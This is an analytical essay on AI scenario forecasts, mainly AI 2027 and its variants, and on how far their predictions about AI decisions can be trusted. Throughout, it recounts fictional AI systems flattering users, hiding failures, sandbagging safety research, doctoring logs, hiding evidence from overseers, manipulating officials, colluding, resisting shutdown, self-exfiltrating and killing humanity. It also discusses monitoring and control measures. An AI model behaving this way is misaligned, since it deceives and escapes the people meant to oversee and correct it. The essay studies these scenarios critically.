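# Scenario forecasts of autonomous AI decision-making and how far they can be trusted

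## What a scenario forecast claims

A scenario forecast is a detailed, dated story that its authors present as a likely future, not only as an aid to planning. The best-known example in artificial intelligence is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* (2025). It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems take over programming, then AI research, and eventually much of the economy and government. The entries cover several months each at first and single months later, with figures for computing power, revenue and electricity use.

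Many of the events in a scenario like this are choices an AI system makes, such as whether to tell its developers the truth, what to advise a government, or whether to use force. The scenario therefore forecasts how AI systems will behave as well as how the technology will develop, and evidence about one may not help predict the other.

### Stories, plans and probabilities

Government foresight units publish similar-looking stories but claim much less for them. In *Back to the Future of Education*, the OECD, which advises its mostly wealthy member states on policy, defines planning scenarios as "intentionally fictional" and containing neither predictions nor recommendations. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five futures, ranging from a slowdown to a "Take-Off" in which AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and leaves the likelihood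 of each out of scope. When the office's staff built the original set in 2023, they chose five important uncertainties and gave each one two extreme outcomes, which made 32 combinations. They removed incoherent combinations until 13 remained, and experts then voted for the five they found most diverse and informative, not the five they thought most likely.

The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI Possible Futures* worked in much the same way, starting with nine yes-or-no parameters and ending with about ten groups of scenarios. It excluded the possibility that powerful AI models are free for anyone to download and no large-scale misuse follows, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more to policymakers. Excluding a scenario for that reason is reasonable in planning but would be dishonest in a forecast.

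A probability forecast of a single event gives a chance that the event will happen, without a story. Anthropic had predicted powerful AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* defines "powerful AI" precisely enough that the prediction could turn out true or false, and puts the chance at around 6%. One outcome cannot refute that estimate, since events with a 6% chance sometimes happen. But anyone can check a forecaster's calibration over many forecasts, meaning whether events given a 6% chance happen about 6% of the time.

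A scenario forecast tells a story, as scenario planners do, but aims to predict, like forecasters who state probabilities. Readers cannot tell from the form alone whether a story is meant as a prediction. In July 2026, the *AI 2027* team released *AI 2040*, another long, dated story, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence (AI far better than the best humans at every cognitive task) until 2040. The team calls it a recommendation, not a prediction.

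### Capability, disposition and delegation

An autonomous decision is a choice that an AI system makes and carries out without a person approving that particular choice. It is ethically loaded when it involves harm, honesty, rights, the use of force or who holds power. Most such decisions are small. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page describes a test in which an AI agent runs a simulated vending machine business for a year, handling stock, prices, suppliers and refund requests. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 agreed to refund a customer for an expired Snickers bar, then kept the money on the grounds that "every dollar matters". The customer was simulated, so nobody lost anything, but the model made a promise and broke it without a person approving either step.

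Three separate facts produced that outcome. The model was able to run the business and handle a complaint (capability), it tended to keep the cash when told to make money (disposition), and the test's designers let it settle refunds alone (delegation). If only the delegation changed, so that a human manager had to see every complaint, the same model with the same disposition might well pay the refund. Improvement in one of the three also need not bring improvement in the others. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* covers a later run in which a newer model set a profit record while ignoring complaints that should have led to refunds. That run included an address for reporting problems to management, but every message sent there got the same automatic reply.

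An employee may be able to do a job alone and still need a signature first, as Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Separating Capability from Permission*. Their framework, which they developed at ExxonMobil, has one five-level scale for what an agent can do and another for what the company authorises. The capability score limits how much permission an agent can get, and within that limit the company decides based on risk, who is accountable and whether anyone could undo a mistake. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, go further and treat autonomy as a design decision. In their view, a crude agent that runs unattended in the background has much more autonomy than one with excellent test scores that must consult its user before each action.

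A system can also act autonomously without permission, by breaking out of its limits and making decisions that nobody delegated. Disposition matters most in these cases, and *AI 2027* distinguishes it from ability in the entry for January 2027. OpenBrain's safety team finds that a model called Agent-2 could hack into servers, copy itself and evade detection, but the scenario leaves open whether the model would "want" to. In a footnote, *AI 2027* makes a more modest forecast about delegation, that most people will at first be reluctant to let an AI assistant buy things unsupervised, but will come to allow small purchases over a few years as the assistants earn their trust.

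A scenario is accurate only if all three kinds of claim hold. The Government Office for Science separates them in its list of uncertainties, asking how fast AI will improve, whether it will act as intended, and "how much autonomy will we grant it". A scenario combines them in one continuous story, so a reader who finds the capability forecast convincing can easily accept the other two claims without noticing.

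### How the authors made AI 2027

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, worked on governance at OpenAI until 2024. In August 2021 he published a shorter scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, and *AI 2027* is in effect its sequel. Eli Lifland ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative. Thomas Larsen founded the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, and Romeo Dean, then a Harvard student, specialises in forecasting AI chips. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it engaging, though he disclaims credit for the forecast in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. All four forecasters had worked on AI safety or AI policy before, so the scenario is the best guess of people who already took the dangers seriously.

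Lifland recalls in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* that he wrote most of a first draft in early 2024. The team wrote the story up to mid-2025, then the next period, and so on until they reached an ending. They then discarded it all and repeated the process. Over 100 people commented, including dozens of specialists in AI governance and dozens in technical work.

The authors also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, role-playing games about how a crisis might unfold. (Their *About Us* page gives the number as "more than a dozen" in one place and over 30 in another.) Each session lasts four hours and has eight to fourteen players. It starts at the point in the scenario, April 2027, when an American company has just built an AI that outclasses human programmers and China has stolen a copy. The authors start there because they consider it the last moment in the scenario that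 comes anywhere close to a robust prediction.

Five research supplements accompany the story, on computing power, timelines, takeoff (the progress from automated coding or research to AI far beyond human ability), AI goals and security. Lifland said in the AXRP interview that the computing figures went more or less straight into the text, while for the AI systems' goals the team listed several hypotheses and picked the one they thought most likely. By his account, the timelines and takeoff work came later, when moving the whole story to 2028 or 2029 would have meant a great deal of rewriting. Those two supplements affected the spacing of some milestones but mainly set out reasoning the team already had. The year in the title is therefore a judgement that the published models support to some degree but did not generate.

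The story has two endings, which split late on, when a committee of officials and company leaders faces signs that the AI is working against them and must choose between racing on and slowing down. The team wrote the "race" ending first and thought it more likely. They added the "slowdown" ending partly to work out what success would require, and partly because they feared that a single ending would make them look surer than they were. The slowdown ending was harder to write. For a while they tried to write a version that would hold up even if making the AI safe took longer than a few months, but they could not find one that seemed realistic.

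### Why 2027: mode and median

Readers most often misread the scenario's date by confusing the mode of a forecast with its median. The mode is the single most likely date, while the median is the date by which the forecaster thinks the event has a 50% chance of having happened. For new technologies, the median tends to be later than the mode, because a technology can be delayed by decades but can't arrive earlier than today.

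A hypothetical forecaster might give AGI (artificial general intelligence, here meaning AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks) a 10% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, with the remaining 45% spread thinly over later years. Her most likely year (the mode) is 2027, but her median falls in 2029, because her cumulative probability is 45% by the end of 2028 and 55% by the end of 2029. She can consistently say that 2027 is the most likely year and that AGI will probably not have arrived by the end of it, since she gives it a 30% chance of arriving by then.

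The authors were in roughly this position. For most of them, 2027 was at or near the mode, while their medians ranged from 2028 to 2035, as Kokotajlo and Lifland later explained. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), points to similar curves on the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold, which peaked around the end of 2027 and had medians in 2031.

Kokotajlo's median forecast was 2027 when drafting began and 2028 by publication, but the team kept the scenario's original dates. At the launch, Alexander explained in Astral Codex Ten that 2027 was still Kokotajlo's modal year and that moving everything "would be annoying". He suggested reading the scenario as 80th-percentile fast, a much weaker claim than many readers took from the title. On that reading, only about a fifth of the futures the team had in mind would move at least as quickly.

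At first the authors explained the difference between their mode and their medians in a footnote, without the numbers. When they published new estimates in the winter of 2025–26, several newspapers compared the old mode with the new medians and reported a large retreat. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) names the Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror. Lifland's median for AGI moved from 2031 in April 2025 to 2035 in January 2026, a slip of about four years, but measured from the 2027 in the title it looks like eight. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved the authors' dates earlier again. The newspapers were wrong, but the authors concede that they had not displayed their old medians very prominently.

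### How such a text can be right or wrong

The AI Futures Project writes in the foreword that its "goal is predictive accuracy", but a few paragraphs later it calls the task "impossible". It compares the task to predicting the course of a third world war in 2027, with even less precedent to go on. It argues that working through a complete story raises questions that vaguer discussion misses, and that concrete claims let others check years later who was right. It offered $100 to anyone who found an error and $2,500 for a good rival scenario.

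A scenario forecast can be accurate even if some of its details don't come true. Lifland told AXRP that the team tried to choose the most likely option on the large questions, such as whether the AI turns out misaligned (with goals its developers did not intend) and whether governments get involved. They then filled in details that they knew to be individually unlikely. Choosing the most likely event at every step would also have produced an improbable story. Suppose, as Lifland does, that each month carries a 3% chance of something wild. Any given month will probably be quiet, but the chance of five quiet years in a row is 0.97⁶⁰, or about 16%. The team therefore had to include some surprises, knowing that those particular surprises would probably not occur.

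Dates are the easiest part of a scenario to check and perhaps the least informative. Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario had the United States restricting chip exports to China in mid-2024. The restrictions came in late 2022, but it would be odd to count the prediction as a plain failure. *AI 2027* says the events it sets in 2027 could plausibly unfold up to about five times slower or faster.

A scenario can get the order of events wrong even if its dates are roughly right. *About Us* says major government intervention is unlikely before someone builds an automated research engineer. If governments step in sooner, the later events in the scenario would start from different conditions.

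The causal mechanism is a separate claim. In the scenario, progress accelerates because AI systems speed up AI research. If AI overtook human experts in 2027 only because companies had built far larger data centres, the predicted date would be right but the explanation would be wrong, and anyone trying to predict 2028 would need the right explanation.

The scenario makes the specific claim that AI systems will come to value, for their own sake, things that are useful for almost any purpose, such as resources and influence. Lifland recalls giving that outcome a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%. So this claim will probably turn out false, even if the broader claim that the systems end up with goals nobody intended is true.

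The tabletop exercises are some evidence of how little the scenario can predict about people's behaviour. Every session begins from the same situation in April 2027. In some, the players running governments do almost nothing and the leading company ends up with the power. In others, China invades Taiwan, and a few have ended in world war.

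## What AI systems decide in AI 2027

In the AI 2027 scenario, the AI systems first make small decisions, such as whether to admit that an experiment failed, and eventually decide to kill almost everyone. A company called OpenBrain builds them in a numbered series. Agent-2, which China steals in February 2027, mostly behaves as its developers want. Agent-3, finished in March, programs better than any human, and OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of it. Agent-4 arrives in September and is better than any human at AI research.

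In October a committee votes on whether to keep using Agent-4, and the scenario splits into two endings. In the race ending, Agent-4 designs Agent-5, which far surpasses people in every field by December. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and begins a new series, Safer-1 to Safer-4, which reaches the same level in April 2028. The Chinese company DeepCent follows close behind in both endings.

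| Decision | Who decides | What is at stake | Who could stop it | Depends mostly on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering users, hiding failures (April 2027) | Agent-3 | Honesty | OpenBrain's researchers | Disposition |
| Undermining safety research, planning a loyal successor (September 2027) | Agent-4 | Honesty, control of later AI | OpenBrain's leaders | Disposition |
| Whether to keep using Agent-4 (October 2027) | Human committee, 6–4 | Safety, weighed against losing to China | The committee itself | Delegation |
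| *Race:* choosing what overseers see (November 2027) | Agent-5 | Honesty, human control | The committee, if it knew | Capability and disposition |
| *Race:* slanting advice to officials (December 2027) | Agent-5 | Political power | The officials who rely on it | Delegation and disposition |
| *Race:* taking humans out of military decisions (2028) | Generals, on AI advice | Use of force | The generals | Delegation |
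| *Race:* killing humanity (2030) | Consensus-1 | Survival | By then, nobody | Disposition |
| *Slowdown:* whether to scheme in plain view (late 2027) | Safer-1 | Honesty | Researchers reading its reasoning | Delegation |
| *Slowdown:* whose orders the AI follows (from November 2027) | Human committee | Political power | Its members, checking one another | Delegation |
| *Slowdown:* bargaining over China's future (July 2028) | Safer-4 and DeepCent-2 | Rights of a whole population | The White House | Disposition and delegation |

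### Agent-3's small lies

Agent-3 tells its users white lies and hides evidence that it has failed. It uses the same statistical tricks as human scientists to make dull results look exciting, and before its honesty training it sometimes invents data. As training goes on, the researchers catch fewer of these incidents, but they can't easily tell whether the model has become more honest or better at lying, because people need several days to check what Agent-3 does in one day.

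Agent-3 passes OpenBrain's honesty tests on well-defined machine learning problems, where researchers can tell a true answer from a false one. On more open questions it tells people what they want to hear. When users ask about politics, it gives the middle-of-the-road view of news outlets and educated elites, unless it knows they disagree, and then it agrees with them. This matters most when OpenBrain's own staff ask about the AI race. Agent-3 tells them there are serious theoretical concerns but current methods seem to be working well, which is what the company already believes. By the summer it is also advising on how to allocate resources and handle the government.

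None of this takes superhuman ability. This part of the forecast is mainly about how the AI systems are inclined to behave, and OpenBrain could have done more about that. Instead, the company puts the burden of proof on anyone who worries, and patches each bad behaviour as it appears without knowing whether the patch removed the cause.

### How training produces the lies

OpenBrain's model specification, which the scenario calls the Spec, sets out how its AI should behave, including that it should be honest. In an appendix, the AI Futures Project explains how a model could memorise such a document and still lie. The model first learns to predict text, which gives it a good grasp of human concepts. OpenBrain then trains it to act as a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, and this works at first. Next, OpenBrain trains it extensively on long tasks, in which the model earns a score for succeeding.

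An automated grader can check whether a program runs, but it usually can't check whether the model reported on the program candidly. Outside narrow areas, honest claims and claims that only look honest therefore get the same score, and if flattering claims score higher, training makes the model more likely to flatter.

The appendix suggests several ways a model might gradually lose its honest character. Its idea of honesty might loosen until convenient wording no longer counts as a lie. It might keep the same idea of honesty but set it aside whenever honesty interferes with finishing a task. It might also come to treat means as ends. A model may begin by gathering information and resources in order to be a better assistant, but working out that justification every time takes computing power, so training gradually removes the step and the model gathers resources for their own sake.

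Agent-4 goes through much more of this training, graded by copies of Agent-3 and of itself. Agent-3 can't follow Agent-4's reasoning, and Agent-4 knows how to look good to Agent-3. Agent-4 comes to like succeeding at tasks and pushing AI research forward, and it treats the rest of the Spec the way a profit-minded chief executive treats regulation. Individual copies don't mind being shut down, since that happens all the time, but the collective tries to preserve itself and gain influence, for much the same reasons that companies and bureaucracies do.

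AI 2027 also assumes that people lose the ability to read the AI's thoughts. A language model that reasons step by step has to write its thoughts as text, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token carries about 16.6 bits of information (log₂ 100,000). In the scenario's March 2027, OpenBrain lets its models pass long lists of internal numbers back to themselves instead. These lists could carry over 1,000 times as much information, but people can't read them. The AI Futures Project concedes that the first systems to automate AI research may still think in mostly faithful English. Misalignment would then be much easier to notice, and the story would be "importantly different and more optimistic".

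### The goals the authors considered

Kokotajlo (2025), in *AI Goals Forecast*, one of the scenario's supplements, sets out six possible answers to the question of what a system like Agent-3 would want:

- It follows the written Spec.
- It does what its developers intended, even where the Spec says something else.
- It follows a distorted version of the Spec or of those intentions.
- It tries to get high scores for their own sake.
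- It pursues things that went along with high scores in training, including all-purpose ones such as knowledge and resources (instrumentally convergent goals).
- It wants something else, perhaps picked up from internet text, or perhaps an objective morality that any sufficiently intelligent system would discover.

A system might also combine goals, weighing several against each other all the time or pursuing different ones in different situations.

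The argument for score-seeking is that any other goal will sometimes make the system lose points, and each time that happens training will push it towards caring only about points. Kokotajlo replies that people and organisations don't usually turn out like that, and that the closest human parallel may be drug addiction. He adds that it is unclear what a score-seeker would do when obviously nobody is scoring, and that if the graders were accurate enough, a system might never lose points by obeying the Spec.

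In the scenario, the AI system acquires instrumentally convergent goals. The supplement raises the objection that the intended goals would also have earned high scores, so the system could have acquired those instead. The scenario's answer is that honesty loses points wherever a grader can be fooled. How convincing this is depends on how often graders can be fooled in training, and the team had no model of alignment comparable to its models of timelines and takeoff. Asked on AXRP how the team had settled on misalignment, Lifland said it was probably just the median view they went in with, and that such views are hard to change. He said he was generally confused about the chance that alignment would go well. He and Kokotajlo also disagreed about what success would look like. Kokotajlo expected an aligned AI to follow the Spec, while Lifland leaned towards the developers' intentions.

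An AI could also go wrong without any hostile aim. In one of Kokotajlo's examples, the Spec requires the system to act in humanity's best interests, and the system concludes that humanity would be better off if its developer slowed down. Acting on this would take time away from its tasks and lower its scores, and if the developers noticed, they would probably treat it as a bug. Training therefore favours a system that believes whatever is convenient for the company.

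"Goals" may not be the right word for any of this. In the comments on the forum version, *What goals will AIs have?*, the draft's writer wonders whether "traits", "principles" or "virtues" would have been better. The choice of word matters to the forecast because the scenario requires Agent-3 only to have a habit of slightly distorting the truth, while it requires Agent-4 to have a plan. Evidence that AI systems have such habits would not show that they will form such plans.

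### Agent-4 plans its successor

By September 2027, Agent-4 does most of OpenBrain's research and runs its cybersecurity. Its main job is to design Agent-5 to follow the Spec, but it intends to make Agent-5 loyal to Agent-4 instead. It does most of its work as instructed, but deliberately underperforms on the small part of safety research that might solve the problem or expose its plan. Unlike Agent-3, which was careless with the truth, Agent-4 knows its goals differ from OpenBrain's and acts against the company on purpose.

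Agent-4 stays inside the company that developed it, whereas the AI in many earlier takeover stories escapes. Lifland explained to AXRP that the leading companies control most of the world's AI chips, so an escaped copy would soon fall behind the systems still inside. An AI that stays can also expect the company, and later the government, to hand it more and more decisions. Kokotajlo and Lifland admit in a footnote that they could be wrong about this. For instance, Agent-4 might find that it can't control its successor's goals, which would make escape more attractive.

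The plan depends on OpenBrain being well ahead of its American rivals. Lifland said the team wrote it that way because OpenAI seemed to be in front in early 2024, and that he now expects a closer race. If several companies were at the front, their AI systems might have different goals, some of the systems might be aligned, and there would be more centres of power to check one another. But the companies would be racing each other as well as China.

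Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, questioned the next step, asking why Agent-4 wouldn't also struggle to give an AI the right goals if people find it so hard. Lifland accepted that the two difficulties are probably related. His main reply was that Agent-4 would put perhaps 1,000 or more times as much thought into the problem as human researchers could. He also thought, with less confidence, that it might be easier for a system to pass on goals it already has than for people to instil different ones.

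OpenBrain's tests suggest that Agent-4 is holding back on safety work, and tools that scan its internal activity detect thoughts about deception and takeover during unrelated tasks. The tools also raise false alarms, so none of this is proof. The safety team wants to suspend Agent-4 and go back to Agent-3 to design something more transparent. The company's leaders are interested in this plan, but DeepCent is only two months behind.

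In another footnote, Kokotajlo and Lifland call it "very plausible" that nobody would catch such scheming, since Agent-4 is already somewhat better than people at this kind of work. In that case there would be no warning to vote on, and the slowdown ending could not begin as written. According to other, more hopeful footnotes, Agent-4 might well care about humans to some extent, and a more careful setup for having AI systems supervise each other might have worked.

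### The 6–4 vote

In October a whistleblower leaks the safety team's memo to the *New York Times*. The White House, already concerned that OpenBrain was becoming too powerful, sets up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government officials. The worried researchers tell the committee that the project now depends on a system that may be working against it. Other researchers and executives answer that the evidence is inconclusive. They add that slowing down would give up America's lead unless the government sabotaged the Chinese project, probably with military strikes, or negotiated a last-minute treaty. As a compromise, the chief executive suggests continuing at almost full speed with more safety training and better monitoring.

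The committee votes 6–4 to continue in the race ending and 6–4 to slow down in the other, so two members changing their minds would reverse either result. Agent-4 has the same abilities and aims in both endings, which first diverge only over whether to keep delegating to it. A reader could therefore accept everything the scenario claims about Agent-4 and still expect a different future because they disagree about how the committee would vote.

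Kokotajlo and Lifland offer only weak evidence about how the committee members would vote. They write, based on personal conversations, that most people at the leading AI companies don't seem to expect to slow down at all. This is relevant to the company's half of the committee but much less to the officials.

### The race ending

OpenBrain makes some quick fixes, the warning signs disappear, and Agent-4 carries on more cautiously. Agent-4 has many conflicting drives and hasn't worked out which it endorses, so it gives Agent-5 the single aim of making the world safe for Agent-4.

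Agent-5 has access to the company's internal messages and understands office politics better than any group of people. It knows what evidence would make the committee stop, and makes sure the committee never sees any. It also steadily supplies evidence that it deserves more trust. The committee can still shut Agent-5 down, but now depends on Agent-5 for the information it would need to make that decision. OpenBrain leaves its monitoring system in place, but Agent-2 does most of the monitoring and is no match for Agent-5.

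People still make some of the most important choices in the scenario. China's leader, frightened by what his safety researchers have told him, offers unprecedented concessions in return for a pause. Most Americans want to negotiate. OpenBrain's leaders argue to the President that it makes no sense to stop while winning, and he agrees.

In December, cabinet officials, military leaders and the most powerful members of Congress begin talking to Agent-5 directly, many of them for hours a day. It plays down arguments for actions that would harm its interests, and quietly trades favours between politicians. It could probably attempt an open coup, but people might still switch it off, so it prefers to work through existing institutions and mostly follows the rules. AI 2027 mentions blackmail only as a possibility, against an especially stubborn official and only when Agent-5 is extremely sure that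 nobody will find out.

The AI Futures Project says this part of the story would work just as well if Agent-5 had only the political skill of a typical corporate lobbyist instead of superhuman persuasion. By this point, the committee decided months ago that things were probably fine, nothing bad has happened since, and China is close behind. If that is right, doubts about superhuman persuasion aren't enough to dismiss the scenario. Sceptics would have to argue that officials would not come to rely so heavily on a useful adviser whose honesty they can't check.

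By mid-2028 Agent-5 still needs permission for high-level decisions, and almost always gets it. These decisions are not formally autonomous, because a person approves each one, but the approval no longer means much. Counting the decisions that need human approval would therefore greatly overstate how much control people still have.

Agent-5 next convinces American commanders that China is using AI to build new weapons, including the means for a nuclear first strike, and promises weapons that can resist them. The commanders are uncomfortable about taking humans out of the loop but do it anyway. China's AI makes the same argument in Beijing. Although the two systems have different goals, they have already agreed to support each other's interests against the humans.

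The arms race ends in 2029 with a peace treaty that the AI systems propose. Both countries replace their AI with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, which is supposed to want both nations to flourish but actually serves a compromise between the two misaligned systems that designed it. For a while life is very good, with cures for most diseases and an end to poverty. Consensus-1 waits until its robot economy can run without people. In mid-2030, when humans have become an obstacle to its expansion, it kills nearly all of them with biological weapons and sends drones after the survivors.

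Many of the authors were unsure that the AI would kill everyone, even if everything earlier in the scenario came true. Lifland told AXRP that he puts the chance of a misaligned AI doing so at under 50%, and that many of the authors were close to 50% when they wrote the scenario. Keeping some people alive would take very few of such a system's resources, and it might do so if it cared about them even slightly. The authors are more confident that humans would lose control. Lifland puts the point of no return in late 2027, more than two years before the killing, and the team had no strong opinion on how long the AI would wait.

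### The slowdown ending

After the opposite vote, OpenBrain cuts the link that lets copies of Agent-4 share their thoughts and brings in dozens of outside safety researchers, who question isolated copies about their earlier work. The copies contradict each other because they can no longer agree on a story. The researchers conclude that Agent-4 had hidden its major discoveries about how AI systems think in order to control its successor, and the company shuts it down.

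The replacement, Safer-1, has to reason in English, which makes it less capable. It speeds up AI research about 20 times, compared with 70 times for Agent-4. It is still misaligned, because OpenBrain trained it in much the same way as Agent-4. But it is safe to use for a while, because the researchers can read its thoughts and would soon notice any substantial plotting.

The researchers also use Safer-1's reasoning to test their training methods. They try many, see which parts of the Spec the model fails to adopt, and train Safer-2, which has the intended goals. Safer-2 can read Safer-3's reasoning, though people no longer can, and Safer-3 designs the superintelligent Safer-4. By then AI systems have written most of the safety tests. The human researchers know they would discover any mistake too late, and some beg for more time but don't get it.

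Lifland told AXRP that all the authors would agree that people in this ending had no good reason to be very confident that things would go well. There is also a weak point near the beginning, where OpenBrain uses the untrustworthy Agent-4 to help train its replacement, Safer-1. Kokotajlo and Lifland mention in a footnote that it does this because research has become too fast for people to keep up without help.

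Once an AI reliably obeys, the new problem is whom it obeys. The Spec is vague, but seems to put the company's leaders at the top of the chain of command. Some of the people in charge start to imagine taking over the world, usually telling themselves that they must act before someone worse does. The AI Futures Project describes two ways this could happen. A few insiders could secretly make the AI loyal to themselves, or someone could use an official position, such as the presidency, to claim command openly. The researchers can read the AI's reasoning, so a secret loyalty would be hard to hide.

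The Oversight Committee consists of five to ten technology executives and about as many officials, including the President. It agrees that all members must approve changes to the Spec and that every member can read everyone's conversations with the AI. As the 2028 election approaches, the committee gives both major parties equal access to the AI's advice. Some members do this on principle, and others because they fear being exposed if they don't.

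An obedient AI does what the committee wants, even when that is dishonest or unfair. In May 2028 the government releases a smaller version of Safer-4 to the public with secret instructions to improve people's opinion of AI. In July, DeepCent-2, the Chinese system, secretly offers to betray China. Safer-4 negotiates a deal that divides the resources of space between them, and DeepCent-2 is willing to let Safer-4 replace China's government with an American puppet state in exchange for a few per cent more of those resources. The two systems then write a decoy treaty for the public. DeepCent-2 lies to its government about the deal, while Safer-4 reports all of it to the White House. Two years later, a bloodless coup supported by drones topples the Chinese government. Elections follow, and then a world government under obvious American control.

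Safer-4 is aligned throughout, meaning that it does what its developers and their committee intend. Most of the committee's members are unelected, and people outside the United States have no say in it. The AI Futures Project suggests that developers could also train AI systems to obey the law, refuse to help with coups, and stay out of genuine constitutional crises, but doesn't know whether the people in charge would choose to. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect the public to eventually work out how much power the committee has, because by then anyone should be able to use a powerful AI to investigate. The committee could prevent this by permanently keeping honest AI away from everyone else, which Kokotajlo and Lifland would count as subverting democracy.

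## How other scenarios describe AI decisions

Both endings of AI 2027 share the same history up to the committee's vote on Agent-4. Other writers have changed parts of this history, and in their versions the AI systems face different choices or never get to make the important ones.

### Several companies, and an AI that resists shutdown

Steven Veld's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, which the AI Futures Project published in January 2026, keeps AI 2027's dates and makes two main changes. OpenBrain now has two American rivals, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, only a month behind it, and Agent-4 fights back when people try to turn it off. Veld also makes alignment slightly easier, the US government somewhat more competent, and AI persuasion more important.

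The first deaths in the scenario result from carelessness rather than a plan to hurt anyone. A hospital network asks NeuroMorph's AI to update the software that dispenses medication. The AI's training rewarded speed, so it removes a safety check that rarely triggers and slows the software down. Four intensive-care patients die. The AI's logs show that it had identified the risk of overdoses but told nobody.

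Agent-4 expects OpenBrain to discover its real goals, and it considers escaping. But an escaped copy would have little computing power and no allies, so Agent-4 lets Chinese hackers steal it and hides the theft. China's leading AI, which is also misaligned, agrees to work with it. Meanwhile, the White House orders Agent-4 and Elaris's model, Elara-3, to test each other. Elara-3 correctly concludes that Agent-4 is working against its makers. But Agent-4 has already doctored its own logs, and it points out whatever looks suspicious in Elara-3's, so the human experts can't be sure which model to believe. The President shuts Agent-4 down anyway, because it is more likely than not misaligned.

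In AI 2027, that would be the end of Agent-4. In Veld's version, Agent-4 leaks copies of itself online and writes to the leaders of several dozen countries, telling them that the US turned on it for refusing to serve American dominance. More than a dozen governments start using it, at first for minor tasks. As international tension rises, many let it run the targeting for drones and missiles.

Agent-4 and its Chinese ally estimate that they have only a 10% chance of taking over the world, so they offer to leave Earth alone in exchange for three quarters of the rest of the universe. Elara-3 reports the offer to the White House, which accepts it. The other two systems hide it from the governments that rely on them. Humanity survives and eventually settles the remaining quarter.

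Veld admits that the deal could just as plausibly have collapsed into world war, and that he chose the peaceful ending largely because it was easier to model. That ending is therefore poor evidence that people could bargain with a hostile AI. The close race is a better-supported change, because Lifland now also expects a close race. It also lets the scenario include AI systems with different dispositions. Elaris keeps its models' reasoning readable for longer than its rivals do, falls behind as a result, and ends up with the only honest system of the three.

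### Ten endings from nine yes-or-no questions

In *Advanced AI*, Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) wrote five scenarios for the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank. Their nine yes-or-no parameters allow 512 combinations, and some of the parameters have measurable definitions. For example, the researchers define "automated AI R&D" as AI agents being able to speed up all AI research and development at least threefold.

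The online version, the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, gives each scenario two endings. In the Plateau scenario, developers run out of good training data and progress levels off by late 2026. AI agents learn to fool the programs that grade them instead of mastering their tasks, and companies take years to fit AI into complicated work. In the better ending, doctors use AI for diagnosis but learn to cross-check it. The worse ending includes a lot of harm, mostly from people who strip the safeguards from a freely downloadable model and use it for hacking.

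Plateau diverges from AI 2027 before any system can automate research, and its claim about capability, which resembles a forecast, has already proved wrong. By July 2026, AI systems had become too good for a leading test of how long a coding task they can complete, as Kokotajlo pointed out in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Plateau's description of adoption could still be right, because security reviews and staff training take time however good the model is.

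In Diplomacy, a model called Nova plants secret entry points in its developer's systems while helping to improve their security. Months later, a user keeps telling Nova to make fast money by trading cryptocurrency. Nova finds one of its old entry points, copies itself to outside servers and makes about $140,000, mostly through phishing and theft. It is using criminal means to do what a customer asked, whereas Agent-4 is trying to control its successors. Nova is clumsy enough that investigators notice, and the scandal leads to an agreement between the United States and China to restrict the release of stronger models.

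In the Arms race scenario, which doesn't require any AI to have goals of its own, both armies automate most of their command structures because people decide too slowly. In one ending, after China invades Taiwan, the systems launch retaliatory strikes within seconds, with minimal human oversight.

Take-off is the closest to AI 2027, though research becomes almost fully automated only in the summer of 2028. By 2030 AI systems run whole organisations, and the people nominally in charge mostly approve what the systems recommend. The scenario then splits into two endings. In one, the systems continue to look after people, although some divert resources to mathematics problems they have come to enjoy. In the other, the systems had only been pretending to care about people, and in 2032 they assassinate dozens of leaders, blackmail others, and build a joint successor that confines humanity to comfortable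 reserves.

None of the nine parameters covers how much authority people give AI. The team considered "quick AI uptake", meaning more than a billion weekly users, but left it out of the core list because it seemed to depend on other things, such as what the systems can do and how hard companies compete. As a result, adoption mostly follows capability in these scenarios. The main exception is an ending of Diplomacy in which a treaty keeps very capable systems locked in secure data centres. None of the ten endings has AI research advancing quickly while ordinary institutions are just slow to adopt AI.

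### AI 2040: a recommendation with forecasts inside it

In the AI Futures Project's own alternative, *AI 2040: Plan A*, governments act differently. Without intervention, AI would automate its own research in 2030, but in 2029 an American president proposes slowing down together, and China agrees. In AI 2027's race ending, by contrast, China's leader asks for a pause and the Americans refuse. *Plan A* aims to spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a single year, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported.

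*What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) describes a scenario in which neither government has to trust the other, because both declare their AI chips and inspect each other's data centres. All new training stops for most of the first year, while existing models keep running. Each side becomes confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of its computing power. Training then resumes, with almost all research made public, and pauses again in 2035 when AI matches the top human experts in every field.

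In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), AI systems spend the pause working on alignment and many other tasks, but nobody assumes they mean well. Data centres have connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades. AI systems from other companies and countries monitor everything the researchers' systems do and report anything suspicious to people. If a model escapes, the authorities are prepared to bargain with it. Similar AI systems also advise voters and politicians, and the plan relies on this advice to make the public willing to support difficult policies.

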